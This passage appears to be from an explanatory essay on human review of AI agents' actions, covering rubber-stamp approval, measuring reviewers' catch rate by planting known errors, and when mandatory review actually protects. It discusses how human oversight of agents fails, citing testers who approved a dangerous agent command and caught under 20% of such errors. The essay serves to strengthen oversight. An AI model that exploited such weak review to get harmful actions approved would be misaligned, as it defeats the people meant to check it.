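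Nominal review is hard to recognize from approvals alone. An experienced programmer can read a ten-line change properly and approve it without comment, so the silent approvals at He's company don't prove that nobody looked. Time per case is more revealing. A doctor who confirms one of an insurer's automated refusals every few seconds can't have read the patients' files. A company can log how long each reviewer keeps the evidence open, and should worry if most approvals take less time than it takes to read the invoice.

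*Humanwashing* (2026) calls a typical definition of "human in the loop" "sufficiently vague as to be practically meaningless". Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can even do harm. Officials may adopt a flawed algorithm on the assumption that a person will catch its errors, then use that person's presence to escape blame. This argument is convincing where nobody has measured what the reviewers catch, but less so as a case against all review, since people clearly improved on the software at identifying birds.

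### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can measure *d* by slipping known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch, as the vendor did with Anthropic's testers. The wholesaler could plant 30 wrong invoices among the 3,000 that a clerk sees in a month. If the clerk catches 27, the catch rate is probably between 74% and 97%. That is precise enough to tell a careful clerk from one who approves everything, but not a good clerk from an excellent one.

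The details matter:

- The planted errors should resemble real ones. A bill for a million dollars is too easy to spot, while a wrong digit in a bank account number is a fair test.
- They should be rare. If one invoice in five is wrong, the clerk will be far more alert than usual, and the measured catch rate will be too high.
- Some should come late in the day and after long runs of correct payments, when attention is likely to be lowest.
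- The payment software must refuse to send a planted payment even if the clerk approves it.
- The company should report the catch rate for each kind of error, because a clerk who catches every duplicate may miss every false bank account.

Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not which errors are planted. Some will dislike the practice, particularly if managers use the results to punish individuals. But if several clerks miss the same error, the cause is probably the screen or the workload.

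To measure *f*, a second person has to check the payments the clerk blocked and count how many were correct, because planted errors don't measure it. The company also can't plant an error nobody has thought of, so the rate measured with planted errors covers only familiar kinds of failure.

### When a required reviewer adds protection

Mandatory human review is most likely to help if the reviewer has knowledge or evidence that the agent lacks, enough time to use it, and the power to refuse without being punished for the delay. The company should also measure the catch rate. If it is below 20%, as it was for Anthropic's testers, the review shouldn't move the agent to a lower tier.

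Knowledge is the hardest condition to meet, because companies often buy an agent to do work their staff can't do well. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of AI advice on skin conditions. Its lead author, Orson Xu, said the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray by it. A small clinic without a dermatologist may need the software more than a large hospital does, but its staff are less able to check the advice.

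One response is to have people decide the things they understand and leave the rest to other safeguards. The law firm McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* advises healthcare providers to define which actions an AI may take alone, such as following a protocol set by a physician, and which need a physician. A diabetes specialist can judge a patient's maximum insulin dose much better than they can check hundreds of daily doses. The wholesaler's plan already divides the work this way, since staff control new suppliers and payment limits cap losses on routine invoices.

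Defenders of mandatory review can reply that even a weak reviewer carries responsibility. If an agent wrongly stops a disabled person's benefits, that person needs someone who has to listen, and "the software decided" is not an acceptable answer. Responsibility may also help reviewers catch more mistakes. Anthropic's testers risked nothing by approving a dangerous command. A programmer who could lose a week of work might have read it more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

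But responsibility works this way only if the reviewer could have prevented the harm. A clerk with nine seconds per payment can't, and blaming the clerk lets the manager who set that pace avoid responsibility. Review after the fact can also provide someone who listens and can reverse the decision, without anyone having to approve thousands of actions in advance. Where a company does require approval, it should name a manager who receives the catch rate every month, has the authority to slow the agent down, and answers for the errors if the rate is too low.
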